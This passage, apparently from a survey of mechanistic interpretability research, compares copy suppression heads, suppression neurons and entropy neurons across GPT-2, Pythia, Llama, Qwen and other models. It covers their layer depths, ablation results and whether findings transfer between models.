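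No one seems to have published ablation tests of entropy neurons in OLMo or in any mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. An entropy neuron in one of these MLPs could act only on the tokens that reach it, so to regulate its confidence on every token, the model would need entropy neurons in several MLPs or in one that every token passes through.

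## Tasks in which late layers lower a particular answer

Some researchers start from a behavior instead of a type of component. They choose a task with a few possible answers and trace which parts of the model favor each one. They have found late-layer suppression this way in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, whose heads nobody seems to have searched for copy suppression. But a component that lowers one answer in one task may not belong to any of the three kinds, and it may do something else on other text.

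### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* uses prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", which the model has to complete without reasoning first. It tests base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B), Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and the base models did little better. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost every time, while Llama gave the three answers about equally often.

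The models encode the right count. For each letter and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the count from the residual stream, then tested it on new words. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of every model, even when the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to give its answer, so some of the information does not reach that position. A successful probe shows only that the information was available, not that the model was about to give the right answer.

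To find where the answer goes wrong, the researchers applied the logit lens before and after each late component. On about 100 prompts, they measured the gap as the probability of the model's eventual wrong answer minus that of the correct one. The table shows how many percentage points each component added to the gap.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | about 4 | negligible |
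| Attention heads in the last layer | about 9 | about 0.2 |
| Last MLP | about 8 | about 7.5 |

The study reports the same pattern in the larger and instruction-tuned models but gives no comparable figures for them. For Gemma, it shows the models' answers and the results of swapping activations between prompts. Gemma therefore clearly shares the behavior, but the evidence that the same components cause it is much weaker.

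The gap can widen without a component lowering the correct answer's logit. For example, if "1", "2" and "3" each have a probability of 33%, the correct answer is "2", and an MLP raises the logit of "1" by 1, the probabilities become 58%, 21% and 21%. The gap grows by 36 points although no logit has fallen. The study also reports that Qwen's last layer raises the probability of "1" by about 30 points. If that figure is comparable with the 17 points in the table for the same layer, that layer must also have raised the probability of the correct answer by about 13 points.

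Another problem is that the researchers measured the gap only on prompts the model answered wrongly, where some component had to put the wrong answer ahead. A comparison with prompts the model answered correctly would show whether the last layers oppose the correct answer in general or just favor "1".

The best candidate for real suppression is a single head in Qwen2.5-3B, L32H4. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with a changed word or letter, then replaced the head's output with its output from the original prompt. This should have moved the model back toward the original answer, but it moved the model further away, by 10% to 15% of the difference between the two prompts. The test used only prompts where the model had favored the correct answer, so the head seems to suppress that answer even when the model gets it right. The study places the head in the final layer, but Qwen2.5-3B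 has 36 layers, so L32 would be the fourth from last. In that case the head can't be responsible for the 9 points in the table.

L32H4 may be a negative head, but it can't be performing copy suppression here, because the correct number doesn't appear in the prompt. The MLPs could contain suppression neurons for number tokens, or prediction neurons for "1". All these models have gated MLPs, so telling the two apart would require recording the sign of each neuron's activation, and the study doesn't examine individual neurons. So far, the late MLPs resemble the three kinds of suppression component at most in their effect.

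### A remembered fact against a false claim

Copy suppression is much easier to recognize when the prompt contains the word the model might repeat. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can repeat "Google" or recall "Apple". GPT-2 Small favored the false answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

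In direct logit attribution, L10H7 and L11H10 supplied 33% and 37% of the total contribution against the false answer, "Google". Both attend to "Google" and lower its logit, but do little to raise the correct answer, "Apple". The heads that most strongly favored "Google" included L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the name movers from the IOI task. The same heads therefore oppose each other in both tasks, but the suppression lowers the correct answer in IOI and the false answer here.

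Ortu and colleagues found three heads with a similar role in Pythia 6.9B. In each model, they then multiplied the selected heads' attention to the false word by 5, which strengthens the heads' output from that position. The table compares the results with two other studies. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) used questions about capital cities and scaled a head's whole output. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated Ortu and colleagues' experiment and extended it to Llama 3.1 8B.

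| Model | Strengthened heads | True answers before | True answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | L10H7, L11H10 | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | 30% | 50% |
| Pythia 1.4B (capitals) | L15H7 | 43% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L28H15, L31H14 | 15% | 22% |

The GPT-2 result held after a correction to the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts that the model completes correctly when the false claim is absent, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small did so for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. With stricter filtering, strengthening the two heads still raised the share of true answers from 5% to 46%.

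### Suppressing falsehoods or suppressing copies

These heads might lower "Google" because the claim is false, or because the model is about to repeat that word from the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two explanations in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* by putting the true answer in the prompt: "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads target falsehoods, strengthening them should barely lower "Apple".

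When the researchers multiplied the heads' attention by 10, accuracy fell considerably, with GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B each giving the true answer less than 70% of the time. Pythia's other answers were mostly "the" or "also". On the original prompts, strengthening random heads in GPT-2 by the same amount mostly left its answers unchanged, so the drop probably isn't a general effect of changing attention. Campregher and colleagues conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

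This result agrees with the much more detailed evidence on L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. It is also good evidence about what the three Pythia heads write, since they lower the repeated word whether it is true or false. But nobody seems to have tested whether these heads attend to "Google" because the model is predicting it, so they are only probable copy suppression heads. The researchers also strengthened them together, so the result might not hold for each one separately.

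Suppressing the false word doesn't by itself make a model give the true one. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2, the subject contains the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". With attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts. On the rest, it gave the true answer only 23% of the time and neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Much of the apparent factual recall was therefore another kind of copying, from the product's name. Pythia 6.9B depended less on such hints. On prompts without them, strengthening its heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

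The Pythia heads are also more specialized by topic than those in GPT-2. L20H18 strongly favors the true answer when the answer is a place or a language, but has little effect when it is an organization. L24H5 favors the false answer for places and the true one for languages. Its average effect over all the prompts is close to zero, so ranking heads by average effect would miss it. L10H7 favors the true answer in every category, although by varying amounts, and its OV circuit suppresses most of the vocabulary. If the Pythia heads are copy suppression heads, each may suppress answers on different subjects. However, these figures measure the difference between two logits, so they don't separate the effect of lowering the false answer from that of raising the true one.

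The same ambiguity makes it hard to classify L15H7, a head that Yu and colleagues found in Pythia 1.4B. In their prompts, they told the model, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. They call L15H7 a memory head because it favors "Warsaw" over "London". When they multiplied its output by −0.7, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share that came from memory fell from 43% to 4%.

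This is a large effect for one head, but it has two possible explanations. Reversing the output of L15H7 could lower "Warsaw", if the head normally raises it, or raise "London", if the head normally lowers it as a copy suppression head would. Measuring each city's logit separately would settle this. Yu and colleagues also applied a singular value decomposition to the head's weights and found that its main output directions correspond to geographical words. They interpret this as the head promoting such words. But the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, because reversing both it and its paired input vector leaves the matrix unchanged. The decomposition therefore shows which words the head affects, but not whether it raises or lowers them. The head also failed to control answers on a broader set of facts, which suggests that its role is tied to geography.

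### How the prompt creates the conflict

Induction heads work especially well on prompts that repeat a sentence almost word for word, so copy suppression heads have a lot to suppress. Dotsinski and colleagues reduced the repetition by replacing the second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 Small, with its heads unchanged, then favored the true answer on 49.8% of prompts, compared with 5% in the original format. Rewording seems to have helped about as much as strengthening the two heads, although the two sets of prompts were not identical.

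Smaller changes to the prompt also affected the results. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words and strengthened L10H7 and L11H10 each time, the share of true answers ranged from 31% with "Review" to 50% with "Validate". When the prompts were grouped by subject, strengthening the heads put the true answer ahead only for cars, computers, and internet and telecom products. Nearly all the car and computer prompts are about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually starts with the company's.

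This makes the weak result in Llama 3.1 8B difficult to interpret. Switching off L27H20, the head that most favored the false answer, was no more effective than strengthening the two heads that favored the true answer. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama may use more heads for this task, or that the logit lens may fail to identify the right ones. McDougall and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they found only weak copy suppression heads in Llama 2. Llama's late MLPs might also contribute to the suppression, although removing entropy neurons from Llama 3 8B changed few answers in a similar conflict between memory and context.

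### Late layers that compensate for missing ones

Self-repair experiments detect suppression by removing a component that supports an answer and checking which later components respond. In GPT-2 Small, two copy suppression heads accounted for 39% of the repair on indirect object identification (IOI). In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found a similar response in the MLPs of Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model trained without dropout.

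"The Hydra Effect" used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, it replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with their output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct effect on the leading token's logit changed. A later attention layer often raised the logit more than before, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit, lowered it less.

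The response was strongest in the middle and later layers. At layer 23 of 32, the removed layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variation in the response. Nearly all of that response came from MLPs. Around these depths, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

The normal behavior of these MLPs is more relevant here than the repair. Late MLPs lower the leading token on average, although it is by definition the token the model favors overall and most layers should therefore raise it. This is good evidence of suppression in a large model outside the GPT-2 and Pythia families. It isn't copy suppression by attention heads, since these are MLPs and the answer to a factual question usually doesn't appear in the prompt. The MLPs aren't acting as entropy neurons either, because McGrath and colleagues held the normalization scale fixed when they measured each layer's effect.

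Suppression neurons are the closest match among the three kinds, but the experiment covers only whole layers, so the effect could come from a few specialized neurons or from thousands that each remove a little of what the residual stream already contains. The depletion that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layers of gated models would look much the same in this test.

### Repair without a suppressing component

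In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from GPT-2, Pythia and the first Llama 7B and measured the effect on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change expected from the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. Many late heads in all three families showed some repair, but the amount varied widely between tokens, and removing a helpful head sometimes improved the prediction.

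Part of this repair comes from the final normalization and needs no later component. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model usually shortens the residual stream, which makes every remaining logit larger. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalization scales before and after the removal and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

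Suppose that the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head lowers the scale so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.31$, so normalization alone offsets more than a third of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values.

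An ordinary head also lowers every logit slightly by increasing the norm of the residual stream. Entropy neurons do this too, but these heads were chosen for their large direct effect on the logits. Researchers who measured only self-repair could mistake the effect of normalization for that of a suppressing component.

Another part of the repair comes from neurons. In Pythia 160M, Rushing and Nanda removed attention head L10H11 and looked for the neuron in the last MLP that did most to restore the correct token's logit. On most tokens, this neuron had been lowering the logit and lowered it less after the removal. They call such neurons erasure neurons. In Llama 7B, one neuron out of 11,008 made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. Most of the neurons that contributed most to the repair in GPT-2 and Pythia lowered the correct token's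 logit on average, but in Llama only the top-ranked one did.

The neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia 160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be suppression neurons, which would explain the variation. They didn't check the neurons' output weights, though this would be a simple test in GPT-2 and Pythia. If they are right, an experiment limited to dates would find neurons that suppress years, and one limited to sports would find different neurons in the same layer.

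## How consistent the layer positions are

Studies of these models give layer numbers for 19 attention heads that suppress, or may suppress, particular tokens. Fifteen of the heads are in the last third of their network, and the other four are all in Pythia. The table gives the relative depths of these heads and of two neurons.

| Model | Component | Layer / last layer | Relative depth | Layers after it | What it lowers |
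|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | L8H10 | 8/11 | 0.73 | 3 | Confidence (tokens not reported) |
| GPT-2 Small | L10H7 | 10/11 | 0.91 | 1 | Copied tokens |
| GPT-2 Small | L11H10 | 11/11 | 1.00 | 0 | Copied tokens |
| GPT-2 Small, two Stanford runs | L10H10, L10H7 | 10/11 | 0.91 | 1 | Probably the repeated name |
| GPT-2 Medium | L19H1 | 19/23 | 0.83 | 4 | The repeated name |
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 8/11 | 0.73 | 3 | The repeated name |
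| Pythia 160M | L9H5 | 9/11 | 0.82 | 2 | The correct name |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 12/23 | 0.52 | 11 | The repeated name |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 11/15 | 0.73 | 4 | The repeated name |
| Pythia 1.4B | L15H7 | 15/23 | 0.65 | 8 | The false capital, unless it raises the true one |
| Pythia 6.9B | L17H28 | 17/31 | 0.55 | 14 | A copied answer |
| Pythia 6.9B | L20H18 | 20/31 | 0.65 | 11 | A copied answer |
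| Pythia 6.9B | L21H8 | 21/31 | 0.68 | 10 | A copied answer |
| Llama 2 7B | L26H28 | 26/31 | 0.84 | 5 | Copied tokens |
| Llama 2 13B | L30H24 | 30/39 | 0.77 | 9 | Copied tokens |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L28H15 | 28/31 | 0.90 | 3 | Probably a copied answer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L31H14 | 31/31 | 1.00 | 0 | Probably a copied answer |
| Qwen2.5-3B | L32H4 | 32/35 | 0.91 | 3 | The correct count |
| GPT-2 Medium (Stanford) | Neuron 2882 | 22/23 | 0.96 | 1 | Entropy |
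| GPT-2 Medium (Stanford) | Neuron 945 | 23/23 | 1.00 | 0 | Confidence |

The median depth is about two-thirds for the eight Pythia heads and 0.91 for the other eleven. The table leaves out the two heads in GPT-2 Medium that stood out in the QK test, because McDougall and colleagues plot them but don't give their layer numbers in the text.

The most consistent positions come from GPT-2 Small. OpenAI's model and the two Stanford runs each have a suppressing head in layer 10. If each head's layer were chosen at random from the last four, all three would match one time in 16. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron's best match in a run with a different seed was usually at a similar depth. They suggest that studies of larger models could save computation by comparing only adjacent layers.

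### Does Pythia differ, or did the searches find different heads?

L10H7 suppresses the correct name in IOI, while the three heads that Dahiya and Blondin traced through Pythia's training suppress the repeated one. Some of the difference in depth could therefore come from comparing different kinds of components.

Matching the heads more closely reduces the difference in one case but doesn't remove it:

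- **Both lower the correct name, 12 layers:** L9H5 in Pythia 160M is one layer before L10H7 in GPT-2 Small and two before L11H10.
- **Both lower the repeated name, 24 layers:** L12H12 in Pythia 410M is seven layers before L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium.
- **Same selection method, 12 layers:** Dahiya and Blondin's procedure picked layer 8 in Pythia 160M and layer 10 in both Stanford runs.

The Pythia head comes earlier every time. This is also true for the prompts with false claims, where the heads are at 0.91 and 1.00 in GPT-2 Small and between 0.55 and 0.68 in Pythia 6.9B. So the families probably differ, although each comparison involves only a few heads.

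Untied embeddings alone can't explain the difference, because Llama 2 also has them and its heads are at depths of 0.77 and 0.84. Copying in earlier layers might explain part of it. The name movers in GPT-2 Small are in layers 9 and 10, while L4H6 in Pythia 160M, at a depth of 0.36, copied names for part of training. But L4H6 stopped copying names after about a tenth of training, so the heads in the finished model can't be responding to that copying.

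Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia 160M's IOI circuit, the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, but the copy suppression heads do not. A head that lowers the repeated name therefore doesn't have to come after the S-inhibition heads. A head that lowers the correct name because the name movers are promoting it has to come after both the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. This may explain why L8H9 comes before L9H5, but it doesn't explain why GPT-2 Medium's L19H1 is so late.

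Positions can also change during training. When the successor role in Pythia 160M moved from L5H9 to L11H0, its relative depth rose from 0.45 to 1.00. No one has documented a move this large for a suppressing head, but a position measured only at the last checkpoint may not be permanent.

### Where suppression neurons take over

The survey of 16 models by Lad and colleagues gives the best evidence on neurons. Prediction neurons are most common at about 85% of depth and become rarer in the final 10% of layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them. In some models, the provisional prediction approaches the final one even faster after prediction neurons begin to decline.

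Lad and colleagues describe this pattern for all 16 models but don't list the layer where suppression neurons take over in each one. The next table gives the layer that their percentages imply for each model.

| Layers | Models | Layer nearest 85% of depth | Layers after it | Final 10%, in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | GPT-2 Small | 9 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 16 | Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 24 | GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1.4B, Phi-1, Phi-1.5, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20 | 3 | 2.4 |
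| 28 | Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 23 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 32 | Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, Phi-2 | 26 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 36 | GPT-2 Large, Qwen 2.5 3B | 30 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 48 | GPT-2 XL | 40 | 7 | 4.8 |

There is good evidence that suppression takes over from prediction in the 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, whose MLPs are not gated. For the five Llama and Qwen models, whose MLPs are gated, the survey can show only that neurons acting on small sets of tokens are concentrated in the late layers.

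### Fraction of depth or distance from the last layer

We can predict where a component should be in a deeper model by keeping either its relative depth or the number of layers after it. For a counterpart of L10H7 in a 32-layer model, the first method gives layer $31 \times 10/11 \approx 28.2$ and the second gives layer 30.

The next table applies both rules to heads with similar roles, using L10H7 as the reference for Llama and L8H9 for Pythia.

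| Head | Actual layer | Predicted from relative depth | Predicted from distance to the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, L26H28 | 26 | 28.2 | 30 |
| Llama 2 13B, L30H24 | 30 | 35.5 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, L28H15 | 28 | 28.2 | 30 |
| Pythia 410M, L12H12 | 12 | 16.7 | 20 |
| Pythia 1B, L11H0 | 11 | 10.9 | 12 |

Relative depth is closer in all five cases, with an average error of 2.5 layers compared with 4.6 for the other prediction. This is weaker support than it appears, because relative depth always predicts the earlier layer when the new model is deeper than the reference model. Four of the five heads are earlier than both predictions, so relative depth was certain to be closer for those four. It also misses by about five layers in two of the five cases, which is too much for a researcher who wants to check only one or two layers.

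The two rules give the same answer for a head in the last layer. L11H10 in GPT-2 Small and L31H14 in Llama 3.1 8B are both last-layer heads, so they fit both rules perfectly and aren't evidence for one over the other.

Prediction neurons give clearer evidence. They appear around the midpoint of networks of very different depths, with about six layers after that point in GPT-2 Small and about 24 in GPT-2 XL. Relative depth therefore describes their position much better than distance from the last layer does.

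The position of the late shift to suppression neurons is harder to judge, because Lad and colleagues describe it both as the final 10% of layers and as the final few layers. These descriptions agree for the 11 models with 24 to 32 layers, where 10% is two or three layers, and differ most between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Relative depth is the better measure if suppression neurons take over in the last layer of GPT-2 Small and the last five of GPT-2 XL, while distance from the end is better if they take over in the same number of final layers in both. Counting suppression neurons by layer in these two models would settle this and requires only their public weights.

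Small differences in position may not matter much. When Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent ones, models kept between 72% and 95% of their original top predictions, and most of the damage came from changes near the first and last layers. They also compared the outputs of swapped layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, which have similar numbers of parameters but 48 and 24 layers. In the second half of GPT-2 XL, each swapped attention layer's output stayed much the same and resembled that of the layer it replaced. The attention layers in Pythia 1.4B were more sensitive to their position. A one-layer difference in position therefore probably matters less in GPT-2 XL than in Pythia 1.4B.

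### How the search affects the positions

Direct logit attribution is biased toward late components because it counts only what a component writes directly to the logits. Suppose an early head lowers the logit for "love" by 0.2 directly and by another 1.0 by making a later head copy less. The method attributes only 0.2 to the early head. It would attribute the full 1.2 to a last-layer head with the same total effect, because that head has no later layers to act through.

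This bias affected the search in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues applied the copy-suppression-preserving ablation to every head in layers 9 to 11 but not to earlier heads, which mostly have small direct effects. Only one head in layers 0 to 8, L8H10, exceeded their cutoff for direct effects, compared with 10 of the 12 heads in layer 10. The search could therefore have missed an early head that suppresses copies mainly through later heads.

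Dahiya and Blondin's method has less of this bias, since replacing a head's output changes everything downstream. They still selected layer 10 in both Stanford runs, so the late position in GPT-2 Small doesn't seem to depend on direct logit attribution. The bias also can't explain why Ortu and colleagues found earlier heads in Pythia 6.9B than in GPT-2 Small, since it should push the results later in both models.

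Counts of suppression neurons have a similar bias. The test compares output weights with the unembedding, so it misses early neurons that affect tokens only through later layers. Prediction neurons are identified by the same test, so the bias could make both types look rarer in early layers, but it can't easily explain why prediction neurons give way to suppression neurons near the end. The order of the two types is therefore better established than the absence of suppression from the first half of the network.

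Entropy neurons are reported in the last layer mostly because the search was limited to it. Stolfo and colleagues examined only the last MLP because its output goes straight to the final normalization and the unembedding, without interacting with other layers. They found entropy neurons there in several model families, but did not test whether earlier layers also have them.

Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence from a search that was not limited to the last layer. In GPT-2 Medium, they found an entropy neuron in the last layer and its anti-entropy partner one layer earlier, which a search of the last layer alone would have missed.

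### Why late placement is plausible

A copy suppression head can respond only to predictions made in earlier layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so L10H7 can respond to the name movers in layer 9 but not to L10H0. L11H10 can respond to all of these heads. A later head can correct more of the copying, which is a good reason for copy suppression heads to be in late layers.

However, the argument sets only a low minimum depth. The shortest version of the IOI chain needs a head that detects the repeated name, an S-inhibition head, a name mover and then the suppressing head. With one layer for each, the suppressing head could be in layer 3, a relative depth of 0.27 in GPT-2 Small and 0.06 in GPT-2 XL. Tied embeddings could shorten the chain further, since they favor repeating the current token before the first layer has run. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, yet its suppressing heads are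 among the latest.

The Pythia heads fit the argument more loosely. In layers 3 to 5 of Pythia 160M, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second mention of the repeated name with the stream from a prompt without repetition. The finished model's IOI score fell from 3.79 to −0.33, so information that the model needs passes through those layers. They used layers 6 to 10 at 410M and 4 to 8 at 1B. In each model, the selected head is two or three layers after the range ends. They chose the ranges themselves, so the ranges don't show where the information first becomes available.

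A suppression neuron has to come after a prediction only if it responds to that prediction. The residual stream is a sum, so raising a token's logit by 3 and then lowering it by 1 has the same effect as lowering it first. A neuron in layer 4 could activate in contexts where a year doesn't fit and lower the logits of year tokens before any other neuron had raised them. The need for an earlier prediction therefore can't fully explain why suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons only in the final layers.

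Entropy neurons need a different explanation, because they don't respond to one particular prediction. If a neuron in layer 5 wrote a vector into the effective null space, the vector could stay in the stream until the final normalization and lower the model's confidence there. It would also weaken the other signals that the layers in between receive, because each of them normalizes the stream before reading it. A neuron in the last MLP avoids this side effect. The anti-entropy neuron in layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium can disturb only one later layer, and nobody seems to have measured how much it does.

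## What a finding in one model licenses in another

A researcher could carry over at least five claims from the work on L10H7 to a model that nobody has examined. The table lists them roughly from safest to riskiest.

| Claim | For a copy suppression head | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A component of this kind exists | Some head lowers the tokens it attends to | Good: all six models in the widest search have heads that would lower a name |
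| It works by the same steps | The head attends to a token because earlier layers predict it | Causal tests only in versions of GPT-2 Small |
| It sits at a given depth | Relative depth of about 0.9 | Mixed: several Pythia heads are near the middle |
| It matters as much | Removing its direct effect raises the loss by about 0.010 | Little: the heads in Llama 2 have much smaller direct effects |
| An intervention has the same effect | Strengthening the head produces more true answers | Poor: from 4% to 50% in GPT-2 Small, from 15% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B |

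The second claim needs its own evidence because a model can lower an answer's logit without any suppression component. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with "What is not the capital of Spain?" In Gemma 3 12B, several heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain" in the negated question. They therefore contribute less to the logit of "Madrid", while other components promote an alternative such as "Paris". Judging by the output alone, this looks like suppression, but ablation would distinguish the two mechanisms. Removing a copy suppression head raises the logit of the suppressed word, whereas removing a weakened retrieval head would lower that logit further or leave it unchanged.

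Some components appear at similar depths in different models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a few heads, usually in the first or second layer, that all of its Llama models and two Qwen models need for almost every task. For most components, though, depth alone does not predict well which ones matter in another model. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), Shao, Cohen and colleagues tried to predict which heads and MLPs matter in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from the importance of those in the 1-billion-parameter model. A control that used only depth did no better than a random mapping.

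Comparing how much components matter across models is harder still, because the result depends on how the researcher picked the components. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) used two scores to select retrieval heads, which fetch facts from the context. Of the heads selected with either score, 47% were selected with both in OLMo and 22% in Qwen. Qwen seemed to depend most on its retrieval heads when they were selected with one score, but removing the heads selected with the other made Qwen and Mistral fail equally. The study therefore makes no claim about which model depends on them more.

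### Trott's five properties

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five properties that components in different models could share. The table applies them to the three kinds of suppression component.

| Property | Copy suppression heads | Suppression neurons | Entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional: they do the same job | GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 have heads that lower copied tokens | GPT-2, Pythia and Phi have neurons that lower small sets of tokens | Strong in GPT-2, Phi-2 and LLaMA2, partial in Pythia and Gemma |
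| Developmental: they form at the same point in training | After 2 to 8 billion tokens in several Pythia sizes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Positional: they sit at the same depth | From the middle to the last layer | Mostly the final 10% of layers | The last layer, where most of the searching took place |
| Relational: they interact with the same other parts | They respond to name movers in GPT-2 Small | Several act on the same tokens in GPT-2 Medium | Induction heads affect them in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B |
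| Configurational: their weights have the same geometry | Output points away from the attended token | Output weights have negative skew, which means little in gated models | Output weights lie mostly in the effective null space |

Trott tried the framework on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine training runs of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, at every size. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more strongly. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the six-layer 14M model, for example, the strongest heads were in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The positional results also changed when Trott measured attention differently,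 but the developmental results did not.

This evidence covers only attention patterns, not the heads' effect on the model's predictions. But it suggests that timing during training may be a better basis for comparison than depth, at least within Pythia. Researchers can't compare timing in most other families because those families have no public checkpoints.

Trott considers function the only property that two components must share to count as the same, and treats other shared properties as additional evidence. Whether two components match therefore depends on how one defines their function. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott's blog post about the paper, gives the example of circuits whose removal changes their models' behavior in similar ways. By that standard, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small and L8H9 in Pythia 160M are different, because removing them has opposite effects on IOI. They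 could still be the same if their function is defined as suppressing whichever earlier token the model is about to repeat. This second definition is more useful because it also applies to ordinary text, where the head has to help with prediction for training to preserve it.

Trott also suggests that mechanisms are likely to recur if they operate directly on tokens and clearly help to predict the next one. Copy suppression meets both conditions. A neuron that suppresses years is a weaker candidate, because some tokenizers split years into digits, so there are no year tokens to suppress.

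### Whether small models are a guide to large ones

Tigges and colleagues conclude that circuits found in small models can inform work on larger ones. Their evidence supports this for the kinds of head involved and the order in which they act, in models from one family with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose tasks that small models can do, and they think harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer, might show a different pattern. McDougall and colleagues list transfer to other models as one of two main limitations of their study. The two positions are compatible, because Tigges and colleagues claim that the same types of component recur, while McDougall and colleagues say they can't yet explain how the components work in larger models.

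Gurnee and colleagues' case for automated methods depends on circuits being completely different in every model, but their own results show partial similarity. Only 1% to 5% of neurons matched across models trained from different random seeds, which they take as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behavior. Yet the mix of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer was almost the same in all five models.

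Researchers using automated methods would still need to know about suppression. Many of these methods rank components by ablation, and McDougall and colleagues point out that negative heads and backup heads both distort those rankings. Methods that look only for components that help with a task would miss the negative heads. Trott adds that a researcher with automatically generated descriptions of hundreds of models would still need a vocabulary for saying which models are alike.

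Shao and colleagues train a mapping that uses importance scores from a small model to predict which components matter in a larger one, so the researcher doesn't have to search the larger model for each new task. They score a prediction by keeping only the highest-ranked components, measuring how much of the model's performance remains, and averaging over different numbers of components. From the 1B to the 3B Llama model, the mapping averaged 0.44 on tasks it had not been trained on, while a direct search of the larger model averaged 0.38 over six tasks and random mappings scored 0.25. The mapping worked less well for larger gaps in size and much less well in Qwen 2.5.

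On IOI, the task most relevant to suppression, the mapping scored 0.31, compared with 0.28 when the researchers scrambled the small model's scores first, so most of the result didn't depend on what the small model had learned. The Llama pair is also an unusually favorable case. Meta made both models by pruning the same 8-billion-parameter model, so they may have inherited the same components instead of developing them separately.

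### Across tasks and across models

The best comparison of transfer between tasks with transfer between models comes from research on retrieval heads, not suppression components. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (2026), Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involve extracting facts from companies' annual reports. For each model and task, they ranked the retrieval heads, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

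Removing the heads found on one task usually damaged the same model's performance on the other tasks too. Results agreed much less between models. Anand and colleagues tested whether the tasks whose heads did the most damage when removed from one model were also the ones whose heads did the most damage in another. After they adjusted for the number of heads removed, one model's results explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another's. The models agreed more on which tasks were easily damaged, and the corresponding figures were 18% to 59%. Different models seem to depend on different groups of heads but to be vulnerable on some of the same tasks.

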